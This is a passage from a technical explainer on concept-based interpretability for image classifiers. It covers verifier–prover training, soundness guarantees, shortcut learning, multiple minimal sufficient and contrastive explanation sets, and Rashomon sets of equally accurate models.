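| Linear concept model | 75.4% | 68.6% |
| Nonlinear concept model | 79.3% | 69.0% |
| Merlin–Arthur classifier on pixels | 15.3% | 35.1% |
| Neural Concept Verifier, 32 concepts | 83.3% | 67.0% |
| Its verifier with all 10,000 concepts, before training with provers | 86.0% | 77.1% |

The Neural Concept Verifier had soundness of 99.99% on CIFAR-100 and 99.94% on ImageNet. The pixel version also had high soundness, at 96.3% and 99.7%, but it couldn't classify most of the images. Limiting the verifier to 32 concepts reduced its accuracy by about 3 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 points on ImageNet.

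CLIP learned from far more images than ResNet-50 did, so the higher accuracy on CIFAR-100 is not evidence that the provers help. The two ordinary concept models also used a sparse version of the CLIP scores, so their inputs were not quite the same.

Shorter lists reduce accuracy further. On ImageNet, completeness was 56% with 4 concepts, 65% with 16 and 69% with 64. Training can also be unstable. With 8 concepts on CIFAR-100, the standard deviation between runs was 22 percentage points.

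The clearest evidence that the adversarial prover helps is what happens when γ is zero and the verifier trains only on helpful masks. Completeness stayed high, but soundness fell to 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 10.4% on ImageNet. A classifier can therefore be accurate on its own selector's masks even though other concepts from the same photograph easily mislead it. Even a small γ restored soundness to nearly its usual level.

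The lists vary in quality. For cowboy hats, the most frequent concepts were "fedora", "cowgirl", "rodeo", "southwestern" and "boots". For candles, they were "candle", "candles", "advent", "yen" and "cover". Turan and colleagues didn't remove class names from the 10,000 phrases, so the explanation for "candle" is partly that the photograph matches the word "candle".

The verifier's nonlinearity also makes its predictions harder to explain, though some rules need it. In a toy task where an image belongs to a class if it contains an orange square or a blue circle, a linear layer with perfect information about each shape was right 77% of the time and a small neural network 95%. A nonlinear verifier doesn't add up separate contributions, so the NCC formula doesn't apply to it. The mask shows which 32 concepts the verifier received, but not how much each one counted or which ones mattered only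 in combination.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Merlin–Arthur classifiers come with a theorem that connects completeness and soundness to how informative the selected features are. It deals with two classes. Suppose the helpful prover has selected some concepts for one photograph, and we pick another photograph at random that has the same values for those concepts. Let Q be the probability that both photographs belong to the same class, averaged over the prover's selections. If Q is 1, the selected values determine the class. The theorem states that

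Q ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s/B), where k = κ/α

Here ε_c is the share of examples that the verifier gets wrong with the helpful prover's concepts, and ε_s is the share where the adversarial prover makes it name the wrong class. Each is the share for the class where it is higher. B is the ratio of the more common class to the rarer one, and κ and α describe how the theorem can fail.

κ, the *asymmetric feature correlation*, is large if features that are spread over many examples of one class are concentrated in a few examples of the other. Suppose there are 100 photographs of cardinals, each with a different rare concept, and 100 photographs of tanagers, one of which contains all 100 of these concepts. The helpful prover shows the rare concept for each cardinal, and the verifier answers "cardinal". The adversarial prover can exploit this only for that one tanager, so ε_s is just 1%.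 But each rare concept occurs in one cardinal and one tanager, so seeing it says nothing about the species. In this example κ is 100, and the theorem guarantees only that Q is at least 0.5.

α compares the adversarial prover's success in finding convincing features with the helpful prover's. If the adversarial prover is weak, α is small, and high soundness means little.

With ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.01 and equally common classes, the theorem guarantees a Q of at least 0.94 if k is 1, but only 0.70 if k is 32. In general, nobody can estimate κ or α from the data. Turan and colleagues note that κ can't exceed the number of concepts a mask may contain. They also give both provers the same architecture, as indirect evidence that α is not very small.

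Applying the theorem to many classes means treating each class as a two-way choice between that class and all the others, which makes the guarantee very weak. The theorem guarantees that the selected concepts provide at least H − h(Q) bits of information about the class, where H is the initial uncertainty about the class and h(Q) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probability Q. For two equally common classes, H is 1 bit, so a Q of 0.94 guarantees at least 0.67 bits. For one of 1,000 equally common classes, H is only about 0.011 bits, and the bound is above zero only if Q exceeds 99.9%. For one of 100 classes, Q has to exceed 99%. The guaranteed value of Q is never higher than 1 − ε_c, so average completeness of 67% on ImageNet and 83% on CIFAR-100 leaves a typical class with no guarantee.

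Turan and colleagues present the theory as motivation and don't compute the bound for their experiments. They point out another obstacle in that CLIP scores are continuous. Two photographs almost never have identical values for 32 concepts, so Q can't be estimated from data either. The measured soundness also applies only to the adversarial prover they trained, and a more thorough search might find misleading concepts that this prover missed.

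### Shortcuts in the training data

An adversarial prover can't expose a misleading pattern that holds throughout the training data. Turan and colleagues tested this on CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7, two sets of computer-generated images of simple objects, divided into three and seven classes respectively. In the training and validation images, irrelevant properties are correlated with certain classes. For example, gray cubes may appear with one class in particular. The test images lack these correlations, so a classifier that relies on them does worse there than on the validation images.

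The table shows the drop in accuracy from validation to test, in percentage points, for CLEVR-Hans3 and then CLEVR-Hans7. The rows differ in the share of training and validation images that are clean, meaning they lack the misleading link.

| Clean images | Linear concept model | Nonlinear concept model | Neural Concept Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1 / 5.1 | 3.7 / 7.4 | 5.2 / 6.2 |
| 1% | 5.3 / 5.3 | 4.3 / 5.5 | 2.3 / 3.5 |
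| 5% | 2.0 / 4.0 | 2.3 / 3.1 | 0.7 / 2.2 |
| 20% | 2.2 / 2.7 | 1.1 / 1.2 | 0.6 / 0.9 |

Without clean images, the Neural Concept Verifier depends on the shortcuts about as much as the other models. Its test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 was 94.2%, compared with 95.0% for the nonlinear concept model. With 1% of clean images (105 in total), its accuracy already dropped clearly less than that of either alternative.

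The adversarial prover can only show concepts that are in the image. If gray cubes never occur outside one class, showing a gray cube never leads the verifier to a wrong answer, so the verifier isn't trained to ignore them. A few clean images change this, because the adversarial prover can then show a gray cube from an image of another class.

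## When several concept sets explain one prediction

Even a mask without leakage can mislead, because several minimal concept sets often explain a classifier's prediction for the same photograph, and the mask shows only one of them. This happens with a single fixed classifier, not just across differently trained models.

The earlier rule requires a red crest and either a red beak or a black face. In a photograph that shows all three, only the crest is necessary. The beak and the face have the same role, since hiding either one alone doesn't change the prediction but hiding both does. If the mask returns the crest and the beak, a reader will probably conclude, wrongly, that the beak matters and the face does not.

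Suppose a classifier predicts "cardinal" by majority vote, when at least three of five concepts are present, and a photograph contains all five. No single concept is necessary, and any three are sufficient. Two are not enough, since the other three could be absent. There are ten ways to choose three concepts from five, so there are ten minimal sufficient sets, and each concept belongs to six of them. Two masks for the same photograph could share only one concept. With 21 concepts and a majority of 11, there are 352,716 minimal sets.

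*Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) uses a smaller vote, in which any two of three features decide the prediction and a fourth has no effect. A mask that keeps the first two features leaves out the third, which could replace either of them, as well as the fourth. The mask alone doesn't distinguish between these two omitted features.

### What decides which set a mask returns

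The starting values can be enough. In the rule with the crest, beak and face, suppose the mask always keeps the crest. It keeps the beak with probability b and the face with probability c, independently. The loss is 1 if both are hidden and 0 otherwise, and the penalty is 0.2 per concept. Leaving out the constant cost of the crest, the expected total is

(1 − b)(1 − c) + 0.2(b + c)

The loss is lowest, at 0.2, when the mask keeps only the beak or only the face. Gradient descent changes b, the probability of keeping the beak, at a rate of 0.8 − c, and c, the probability of keeping the face, at a rate of 0.8 − b. The larger probability therefore grows faster, and the gap widens. If b starts at 0.55 and c at 0.50, b reaches 1 when c is about 0.54, and c then falls to 0. If the starting values are swapped, the mask ends up keeping only the face.

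Small differences in predictive strength can also decide which concepts the mask keeps. Suppose the classifier gives "cardinal" a probability of 0.97 given the crest and beak, and 0.96 given the crest and face. The losses are 0.030 and 0.041, so the best mask keeps the beak. A slightly different photograph could reverse this ranking. Training can also end with a mask that keeps the face despite its higher loss, because swapping one concept for the other in small steps would first raise the total loss.

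An L1 penalty on a soft mask can also favor concepts that contribute more to the classifier's score. Suppose the classifier needs two more points to predict "cardinal", and the beak contributes up to four points and the face up to two. The beak needs a mask entry of only 0.5, while the face needs an entry of 1, so the beak has half the penalty. A penalty that counts the selected concepts treats the two alike. Changing the units of the beak score doesn't affect the mask penalty if the classifier's weight changes to match. It does affect a penalty on the weights themselves, as in the lasso, because a score with larger numbers needs a smaller weight.

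The type of penalty and the cut-off can also change the set. As in the earlier two-concept calculation, an L2 penalty or an elastic net followed by a cut-off tends to keep both the beak and the face, although only one is needed, or to drop both and leave only the crest.

### What a reader may wrongly conclude

The first two mistakes are to treat unselected concepts as irrelevant and selected ones as necessary. Both are also possible with real photographs. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a picture of a school bus that a network classified confidently from a small region alone. The network was still confident when the researchers removed that region.

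A third mistake is to infer from two different masks that the classifier reasoned differently. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, use a hypothetical classifier for college admissions. It admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a previous application, a high grade average or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are low. His minimal sets are the exam with the previous application and the exam with the work experience. A selector could return one set in one run and the other in the next, although the decision and the reasons for it are the same.

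Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but she is a first-time applicant without work experience. Her only minimal set is the exam and the grades, which Greg doesn't share. Here the reasons do differ, but you have to compare all the minimal sets to be sure.

The fourth mistake is to conclude that a classifier ignores a sensitive attribute because a mask leaves it out. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's classifiers admits applicants with good grades who also either passed the exam, are male or come from a rich town. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. A mask might return only her grades and exam result, but her grades and hometown are also a minimal set. The classifier admits a woman with good grades who failed the exam if she comes from a rich town, and rejects her otherwise.

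Darwiche and Hirth proved two results about what we can infer from such a mask. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as sex or hometown, could alter it.

- A decision is biased exactly when every one of its minimal sets contains a protected feature.
- A classifier makes a biased decision about someone exactly when at least one minimal set, for any applicant, contains a protected feature.

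Lisa's grades and exam therefore prove that her own admission was unbiased, but not that the classifier is. If the mask had instead returned her grades and hometown, that set would have proved that the classifier is biased, even though her own admission was not. Both conclusions require a set that is sufficient under the strict definition, and the second also requires the set to be minimal. They apply only to the protected features themselves, not to other inputs correlated with them.

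Testing protected features one at a time can also miss bias. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, is male and comes from a rich town. Changing only his sex or only his hometown leaves him admitted, but changing both gets him rejected. His admission is biased, although neither protected feature is necessary on its own.

A sufficient set can also leave out a switch feature without any leakage. Suppose a classifier outputs a when the switch c is 1 and b when c is 0. For an input where all three are 1, {a, c} is a minimal sufficient set, but so is {a, b}, because the output is 1 whatever the value of c. Darwiche and Hirth use a classifier of this form to show that one can't simply read the minimal sets off a list of rules. The rules "a and c" and "b and not c" describe the classifier completely, but neither contains both a and b.

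### How common several explanations are

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs into 49 patches and looked for minimal sets of patches sufficient for the prediction. They blacked out all but a few patches and counted the remaining set as sufficient if VGGNet, an older convolutional network, gave the original class at least 90% of the probability it gave that class on the whole photograph.

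They used *beam search*, which develops several candidate sets at once. The widest version started with the 15 patches that a heatmap ranked highest. In each round, it tried adding more patches to every candidate and kept the 15 best sets, stopping when they were sufficient. It found a sufficient set of at most ten patches for 80% of the photographs, while two common heatmap methods found one for only about half.

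On average, the search found 1.87 sets per photograph when no two sets could share a patch, and 4.51 when two sets could share one patch. The paper rounds these averages to about two and about five explanations per image. It also reports that 79% of the photographs had only one set under the first condition and 59% under the second, which is hard to reconcile with the averages. Under the second condition, 31% had two to five sets. The 2021 article, from the same group, likewise reports that about 30% of images have more than one explanation.

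The safer conclusion is therefore that roughly a third of the photographs had several clearly different explanations, rather than that a typical photograph had five. The count leaves out minimal sets that share two or more patches with one already counted, so the total number of minimal sets must be higher. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) has since applied the same search to superpixels and also collected several minimal sets for one image.

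Exact counts are possible for simpler models, and they can be enormous. In *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees*, Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021) reported 482,185,073,664 minimal sets for one decision tree's prediction on a handwritten digit. Some of these sets had few pixels in common. There can also be exponentially many smallest sets, so looking only at those doesn't solve the problem. For example, if a rule requires at least one concept from each of 20 pairs and all 40 concepts are present, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) minimal sets, each with exactly 20 concepts.

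For concepts in neural networks, the best evidence comes from *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026). An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set in the sense used here. The researchers studied five vision models with lists of 150 to 300 concepts. To hide a concept, they erased it from the network's internal representation of the photograph, then ran the rest of the network to get a prediction.

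One study looked at groups of up to 700 photographs on which a model behaved the same way, such as cars that it recognized. For cars recognized by a ResNet18 network, one search found an average of 43 minimal concept sets per photograph. Trying each set on all the other photographs in the group as well raised the average to 548. For satellite images of lakes that a VGG19 network mistook for pasture, the averages were 195 and 10,234.

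Each group had hundreds or thousands of distinct sets in total, but in most groups ten or fewer covered every photograph. Five were enough with the erasure method that did best for each group in the main results. Sets of one or two concepts usually covered more photographs than larger sets.

A photograph counts as covered if at least one of its minimal sets is on the short list. The list is therefore a reasonable summary of what this network can use to recognize cars. It doesn't show which concepts were necessary for the prediction on a given photograph, since that photograph may have hundreds of other minimal sets.

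The counts also depend on how concepts are erased. One of the three methods produced no abductive explanations within the time limit for any of the four groups in the main results. Some sets are hard to believe. For satellite images of annual crops, one of the most widely shared explanations was the single concept "fairy". For ships, another combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". Such a set may come from a spurious pattern in the network or from an inaccurate match between the concept's name and the internal representation.

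Even a single concept can cover alternative cues. The 2021 article describes a method that extracts its own concepts from a bird classifier. Among downy woodpeckers, only males have a red spot on the head. The method produced one concept that responded to the red spot in males and to a different area in females. If a mask keeps this concept, it counts as one item even though it stands for two different cues.

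### Searching again without the sets already found

The most direct remedy is to find one set, exclude it and search again. After finding crest and beak, we require the next set to leave out at least one of them, which also rules out larger sets that contain both. The search then finds crest and face. A third search finds nothing. If the search is exhaustive, this proves that the list is complete.

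With a trained or fitted mask, we can hold the beak's entry at 0 and refit the others. If the loss stays low, other concepts can substitute for the beak. If we hold the crest's entry at 0 instead, no mask preserves the prediction. Repeating this for each member of each new set eventually finds every minimal set if each fit succeeds, but the number of fits grows quickly.

Exclusions can also speed up the search for a single set. *MiSS* (2026), a method for 3D point cloud classifiers, tests candidate sets and rules out others based on each result. Whenever it finds a sufficient set, it lowers the maximum size for later candidates.

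Huang and colleagues use exclusions to answer a narrower question, whether a particular feature belongs to any minimal set. Their search proposes sets that contain this feature. If a proposed set is not sufficient, later sets must include at least one feature it left out. If it would still be sufficient without the particular feature, later sets must leave out at least one of its other features. The search ends when it finds a sufficient set that stops being sufficient without the feature, or when no candidates remain.

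They tested this on *monotonic* classifiers, where raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. For these classifiers, one can check sufficiency by setting all the hidden features first to their lowest values and then to their highest. They proved that deciding whether a feature belongs to some minimal set is still NP-hard, but deciding whether it belongs to every minimal set takes only one sufficiency check.

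### Contrastive sets

A *contrastive set* is a minimal set of concepts that can alter the prediction if they all change together. It shows what would have to be different, rather than which concepts were enough for the prediction. A necessary concept is a contrastive set with one member.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved that the list of minimal sufficient sets determines the list of contrastive sets, and vice versa. A set is a minimal sufficient set exactly when it includes at least one member of every contrastive set and would no longer do so if any concept were removed. The same holds with the two kinds of set exchanged.

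If a set S contains no concept from some contrastive set, every concept in that contrastive set can change, so the prediction can change and S is not sufficient. If S contains at least one concept from every contrastive set, the concepts outside S can't include a complete contrastive set, so changing them can't alter the prediction and S is sufficient.

| Rule, with all concepts present | Minimal sufficient sets | Contrastive sets | Necessary |
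|---|---|---|---|
| Crest, and beak or face | crest + beak; crest + face | crest; beak + face | crest |
| Crest, or beak and face | crest; beak + face | crest + beak; crest + face | none |
| At least three of five | all 10 sets of three | all 10 sets of three | none |

Ignatiev and colleagues used this connection to find both lists at once. Applied to the first rule, the procedure could run as follows:

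1. The first candidate is the empty set, which is not sufficient. The three concepts outside it must therefore contain a contrastive set. Dropping unneeded members one at a time leaves beak and face.
2. The next candidate must include the beak or the face. The beak alone is not sufficient, and the concepts outside it contain the contrastive set with only the crest.
3. The next candidate must include the crest and one of the other two. Crest and beak are sufficient, so this is the first minimal set.
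4. The next candidate must meet the same conditions without containing both crest and beak. This leaves crest and face, the second minimal set.
5. No further candidate meets the conditions, so both lists are complete.

Every step finds a new set of one kind or the other, but the procedure can't finish in a reasonable time if there are billions of sets. Testing whether a set is sufficient can also be computationally hard when the classifier is a neural network.

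Canizales and colleagues use this procedure with a shortcut. The strict definition requires testing every combination of erased concepts outside the candidate set. They assume that restoring a concept never moves the prediction away from the original class, so they need only one test, with all the concepts outside the set erased. They report evidence for this assumption. They also had to limit the search to 250 rounds and each run to ten hours.

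The assumption can fail for pixels. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) gives an example in which a few pixels of a photograph were enough for a ResNet-50 to recognize a ladybug, but restoring at most 20 more changed the prediction to "eft", a young newt. So when hidden pixels are all replaced with one fixed value, a set can be sufficient while a larger set containing it is not, and the exact link between the two lists no longer holds.

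### Reporting the intersection and the union

When there are too many sets to list, one can report which concepts belong to all of them (the intersection) and which belong to at least one (the union). For the first cardinal rule, the intersection is the crest, and the union is the crest, beak and face. The crest was therefore necessary, and the beak and face were relevant but replaceable.

The intersection is easy to find, since it takes one sufficiency check per concept, or 312 checks for the bird classifier. The union is usually harder. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that the minimal sufficient sets and the contrastive sets have the same union, so one can find it from whichever list is easier to compute. For decision trees, Audemard and colleagues showed that all contrastive sets can be found efficiently, even when there are too many sufficient sets to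 list.

Audemard and colleagues also propose a more detailed summary, the share of minimal sets that contain each feature. In the five-way majority vote, each concept appears in 60% of the minimal sets. Calculating these shares requires counting all the minimal sets, which is hard in general but was practical in many of their tests.

The intersection and union leave out how the concepts combine. If a rule requires at least k of five concepts and all five are present, the intersection is empty and the union contains all five for any k from one to four. Both are therefore the same whether the rule needs one concept or four.

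A logical formula keeps this information. Darwiche and Hirth define the *complete reason* for a decision as the statement that at least one of its minimal sets is present. For Lisa, this is "good grades, and either the exam or a rich town". For the rule with 20 pairs, a million minimal sets reduce to a formula with 20 short conditions, one per pair. Each pair is also a contrastive set, because the rule fails if both its members are absent.

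*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) notes that such a formula can be compact even when the number of minimal sets is exponential. If the classifier is available as a suitable logical circuit, computing the formula takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Researchers have converted some types of neural network into such circuits, but this adds a step, and the formula may still be too long for a person to read.

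Some of the alternatives may also appear only because the analysis allows impossible inputs. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring the links between features can greatly increase the number of redundant explanations. They compare explanations by *coverage*, the set of examples each one explains. Suppose every bird with a black face also has a red beak. Then crest and beak cover every bird that crest and face cover, and possibly more, so the explanation using crest and face is redundant. Dropping it shortens the list but hides that the classifier responds to black faces. Whether to drop it depends on whether the explanation is meant to describe the model or the data.

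### Sets that are both sufficient and decisive

Kelly and Chockler look for a single set that preserves the classification when only that set is kept and changes it when only that set is hidden. They call a minimal set of this kind a *complete explanation*, which is not the same as a complete reason.

Such a set can reveal that the classifier has another way to reach the same prediction. If the rule for "cardinal" is "crest, or both beak and face", the crest alone passes the first test but fails the second, because the beak and face still give "cardinal" when the crest is hidden. The complete explanations are crest with beak and crest with face, and both show that hiding only the crest would not change the prediction.

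Complete explanations aren't unique either. For the rule "crest, and beak or face", both crest with beak and crest with face pass the two tests. In the majority vote, all ten sets of three pass. The second test shows that a set is decisive as a whole, but it doesn't show that each member is necessary.

Kelly and Chockler proved that deciding whether a set is a complete explanation is co-NP-complete, which makes an efficient exact method unlikely. Their program instead ranks the pixels by estimated influence and adds them in that order until the set passes both tests. This took about 6 seconds per image for a ResNet-50 and 16 seconds for a newer transformer network. The resulting set depends on the ranking and may include unnecessary pixels.

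The second test also shows what the network predicts from the rest of the image. In one photograph of a colobus monkey, hiding the complete explanation changed the prediction to "guenon", another kind of monkey. The network therefore needed the hidden region to identify the species, but the rest of the image was still enough to identify a monkey.

The average sufficient set covered about 4% of the image. When Kelly and Chockler also required the classifier to be exactly as confident as it was on the original image, the average complete set covered about 53%. A set that reproduces the whole output can therefore be too large to be a short explanation.

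### Showing several sets to people

Shitole and colleagues tested whether people benefit from seeing several sets. Their *structured attention graph* starts with up to three minimal sets that overlap as little as possible. Below each set, it shows how the network's confidence changes as patches are removed one at a time, until the confidence falls below 40%.

One of their graphs explains why a photograph of a seashore was classified as a shopping cart. The network's confidence in "shopping cart" was above 83% when a fence and its reflection were both visible, and 52% when only the fence was. The reflection alone was not enough. A single heatmap could highlight both regions but would not show how they jointly affect the prediction.

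In the main user study, 60 students saw two copies of each of ten photographs, with different parts hidden in each copy, and predicted which copy the network would classify more confidently as the original class. Students with the graphs answered 8.6 of 10 questions correctly on average, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for students with heatmaps from two other methods. The 2021 article reports that the graphs increased accuracy from 57% to 86%.

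The study tested a favorable case. According to the article, the task focused on images with multiple explanations, and the graphs show the network's confidence for partly hidden versions of the same photograph, which is close to what participants were asked. The study therefore shows that people can use this information to predict a classifier's behavior, but it doesn't show that the graphs would help them notice a wrong classification.

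How the sets are presented also matters. Clicking on one of the two copies highlighted the parts of the graph that overlapped with it, and accuracy fell from 86% to 66% without this feature. In a follow-up with 40 more students, scores were also significantly lower when only the minimal sets were shown, without the smaller sets below them. Even with highlighting, students needed about 70% more time than with heatmaps.

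Computing the graphs also takes longer. The widest beam search averaged 28 seconds per photograph, compared with 3 seconds for Grad-CAM, one of the heatmap methods.

### When one short set is enough

Sometimes the alternatives barely differ. Audemard and colleagues suggest treating one minimal set as representative if most of its members are necessary and it leaves out few relevant features. Suppose a mask keeps five concepts, four of which are necessary, and only one concept outside the mask is relevant. The only alternative then replaces the fifth concept with the one outside the mask. A reader who sees the five concepts and a note about this substitute therefore knows every minimal set.

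For the cardinal, "red crest, and either a red beak or a black face" is hardly longer than "red crest and red beak". When the full formula is too long, an explanation can still show a single set and mark which members are necessary, which takes one additional check per member.

One set can also be enough to reveal a fault. The 2021 article describes a network trained on more than 10,000 images to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A fitted mask sometimes highlighted a printed character in the corner, and when the researchers kept the character and blurred the chest, the network still diagnosed COVID-19. This would be a problem even if other sets were also sufficient. Networks trained after the characters had been removed generalized much better. If the mask had highlighted the lungs instead, the explanation would have looked reassuring, even though the character alone might still have been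 enough for the diagnosis.

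## When equally accurate models rely on different concepts

The alternative sets in the previous section all belonged to one classifier. A new classifier trained on the same photographs can rely on different concepts, even if it is equally accurate.

Suppose that, in the training photographs, one species always has barred wings and a hooked beak, and no other bird has either. Both concepts score 1 for this species and 0 for the rest. One classifier could compute 2 × wing, another 2 × beak, and a third wing + beak. All three give 2 for this species and 0 for every other bird, so no test on these photographs can distinguish them. For a bird with barred wings and a straight beak, they give 2, 0 and 1. Determining which concept a classifier ought to use would require birds with only one of these features, and there are none in the training data.

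The result then depends on the penalty, the random starting weights and the order of the training examples. A mask keeps the wing for the first classifier and the beak for the second. Each mask correctly describes its own classifier, but neither shows that the concept it drops is less useful for recognizing the species.

Such ties don't require near-duplicates. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with two independent variables, x₁ and x₂, and a third, x₃ = x₁ − x₂. If the outcome depends on x₁ + x₂, which also equals 2x₁ − x₃ and 2x₂ + x₃, then any two of the three variables are enough, so there is no single correct set of relevant variables.

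The list of available concepts can also change. In 2023, *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* compared two lists of ImageNet concepts generated by GPT-3, a language model since replaced by much stronger ones. After filtering, the lists had 4,523 and 4,380 concepts. Accuracy was almost identical, at 71.95% and 71.89%, but the concepts and weights behind individual predictions could differ considerably.

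### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman called the existence of many different but equally good models the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The *Rashomon set* contains all models whose loss is within a chosen tolerance ε of a reference model's loss. For concept bottleneck models, where g predicts the concepts and f computes the label from them, it is

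R(ε) = { (f, g) : L(f, g) ≤ L(f_ref, g_ref) + ε }

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure L on validation data as the share of wrong labels plus the share of wrong concepts, and set ε to 0.03. If the reference model gets 8% of labels and 5% of concepts wrong, its loss is 0.13, and the set includes every model with a loss of at most 0.16. A model could therefore get 9.5% of labels and 6.5% of concepts wrong, or 11% of labels and 5% of concepts, and still belong to the set.

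For neural networks, the set of equally accurate models is infinite, but many of its members have different weights and compute almost the same function, so a large set is not evidence of variety. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* by training pools of 100 networks on five datasets. In each pool they varied the starting weights, the order of the data, the random dropout of units during training, or all three.

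On the three tabular datasets, varying the starting weights usually produced the smallest Rashomon sets, because the networks' accuracies varied more and fewer came close to the best one. But the networks in these small sets often disagreed more about individual examples than the networks in the larger sets did.

Apicella's group also compared which features mattered to two networks that gave the same answer for the same input. They listed each network's k most important features and measured the overlap, which is the share of features that appear in both lists. If two top-five lists have three features in common, the overlap is 0.6. On the tabular data, the overlap was generally lowest when the starting weights varied. On images, the source of randomness made less difference. Someone who tests a mask by reshuffling the data, but always starts from the same weights, may therefore overestimate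 how stable it is. A low overlap doesn't prove that two networks compute their answers differently, since the importance scores are estimates.

### Searching for models that differ

Retraining produces different models only by chance. Feng's group instead trains M models together and rewards them for differing. All the models share one frozen, pretrained image network. Each model has its own small *adapters*, which add slight changes on top of the shared weights, and its own linear layers for concepts and labels.

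An adapter replaces a weight matrix W with W + U_m·V_m, where U_m and V_m are narrow matrices that belong to model m. The models can therefore differ in how they detect concepts as well as in how they weight them. For a 384-by-384 matrix, an adapter of width 8 has 6,144 trainable numbers instead of 147,456.

Training minimizes

max_m L_Y(m) + λ · max_m L_C(m) − (α/M) · Σ_m D_m

where L_Y(m) and L_C(m) are model m's label and concept losses. Using the worst loss instead of the average prevents a few good models from compensating for a bad one. D_m is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between model m's concept scores and those of the other models, and α controls how strongly training rewards variety.

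Suppose two models correctly detect barred wings and a hooked beak, where any positive score means the concept is present. If one model gives them scores of 4 and 0.5 and the other gives 0.5 and 4, the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores is only 0.25. The first model's prediction can then depend mostly on the wings and the second's mostly on the beak. But the classifier's weights could cancel this difference, so dissimilar scores alone don't prove that the models use different concepts.

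Feng and colleagues therefore also measured how much each concept contributed to the predictions. They trained ten models with their method and ten from different random seeds, and listed each model's ten most important concepts. The table shows how many different concepts appeared on these lists, counting only models in the Rashomon set. AwA2 contains photographs of 50 kinds of animal, and HAM10000 photographs of skin lesions.

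| Dataset | Random seeds | Feng's method |
|---|---|---|
| AwA2 | 43 | 59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36 | 61 |
| CUB | 51 | 63 |
| HAM10000 | 36 | 57 |
| CelebA (only 6 concepts) | 6 | 6 |

If all ten models had the same top ten, the count would be 10. So ordinary retraining already changes the top concepts a great deal, and the new method changes them more. These lists are rankings rather than masks because the models have no sparsity penalty, which Feng and colleagues leave to future work.

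An experiment on classifying tigers gives more direct evidence. The researchers reversed the scores of five concepts at a time, chosen from eight such as "stripes", "orange" and "claws". The same change did not affect some models' accuracy on tigers but reduced other models' accuracy by up to 99.5%.

The models trained with a reward for variety had label accuracy similar to or better than that of models trained from different random seeds, but slightly lower concept accuracy on CIFAR-10. For two similar birds, their average accuracy was higher than that of the random-seed models: 92.0% versus 88.7% for the indigo bunting, and 81.3% versus 72.7% for the blue grosbeak. The reward may not explain all of these differences, because the random-seed models were made by retraining the whole network instead of using adapters.

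On AwA2, the method needed 2.8 GiB of memory, compared with 37.1 GiB for ten separate models, but it took 176 passes through the data instead of 34. Increasing the number of models to 30 on CIFAR-10 led to higher losses and more similar concepts across models. A search like this can show that alternatives exist, but failing to find any doesn't prove that a concept is indispensable.

### Using disagreement to abstain

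If equally accurate models disagree about a photograph, a system can ask an expert instead of giving an answer. Feng and colleagues let their ten models vote. If the leading answer's share of the vote is below τ, an expert says whether one particular concept is present. Each model then gets a weight proportional to exp(−loss), where the loss measures its errors on the concepts the expert has labeled. This repeats until the leading answer's share reaches τ. If the system reaches its limit on questions first, it abstains.

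For example, suppose six models vote for one diagnosis and four for another, and τ is 0.8. The expert labels a concept on which the six models have a loss of 0.1 and the other four have a loss of 2. The first diagnosis's share of the vote rises from 60% to 91%, so the system gives that diagnosis.

The researchers tested this on beavers in AwA2 and on dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, in HAM10000. They compared it with the same procedure using models trained from different random seeds, and with an earlier method that estimates the uncertainty of a single model. With the varied models, the procedure answered more cases, needed fewer questions and was more accurate on the cases it answered. These results are promising but cover only one class from each dataset. If all the models have learned the same mistake, their predictions will match and won't trigger a question.

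### Correct labels from wrong concepts

So far, "wing" and "beak" have meant the same thing in every model. When models learn concepts without concept labels, the meanings can also differ between models. A model takes a *reasoning shortcut* when it predicts the correct labels using concepts with the wrong meaning. If the model also learns the rule that turns concepts into labels, the concepts, the rule or both can be wrong. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call this a *joint reasoning shortcut* in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*.

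In the main example, a model receives images of two handwritten digits and predicts whether their sum is odd. The intended concepts are the ten digits, but the model can map every even digit to 0 and every odd digit to 1 and still label every pair correctly.

Now suppose the training pairs are even–even, odd–odd and odd–even, but never even–odd. The model can reach perfect training accuracy by subtracting the second number from the first, which gives 0, 0 and 1. But both its concepts and its rule are wrong, and it gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one.

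Bortolotti and colleagues define what it would mean to learn the intended concepts and rule. Each learned concept must match exactly one true concept, though its name and the names of its values may differ. The rule must also give the right label for every combination of true concepts, including those missing from the training data. They proved that label training alone guarantees this under four conditions:

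- The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
- The true concepts determine the label.
- The model can't become more confident in a label by spreading its belief over concept combinations that lead to different labels.
- No deterministic shortcut exists, meaning that no other fixed assignment of concepts and rule reproduces all the training labels.

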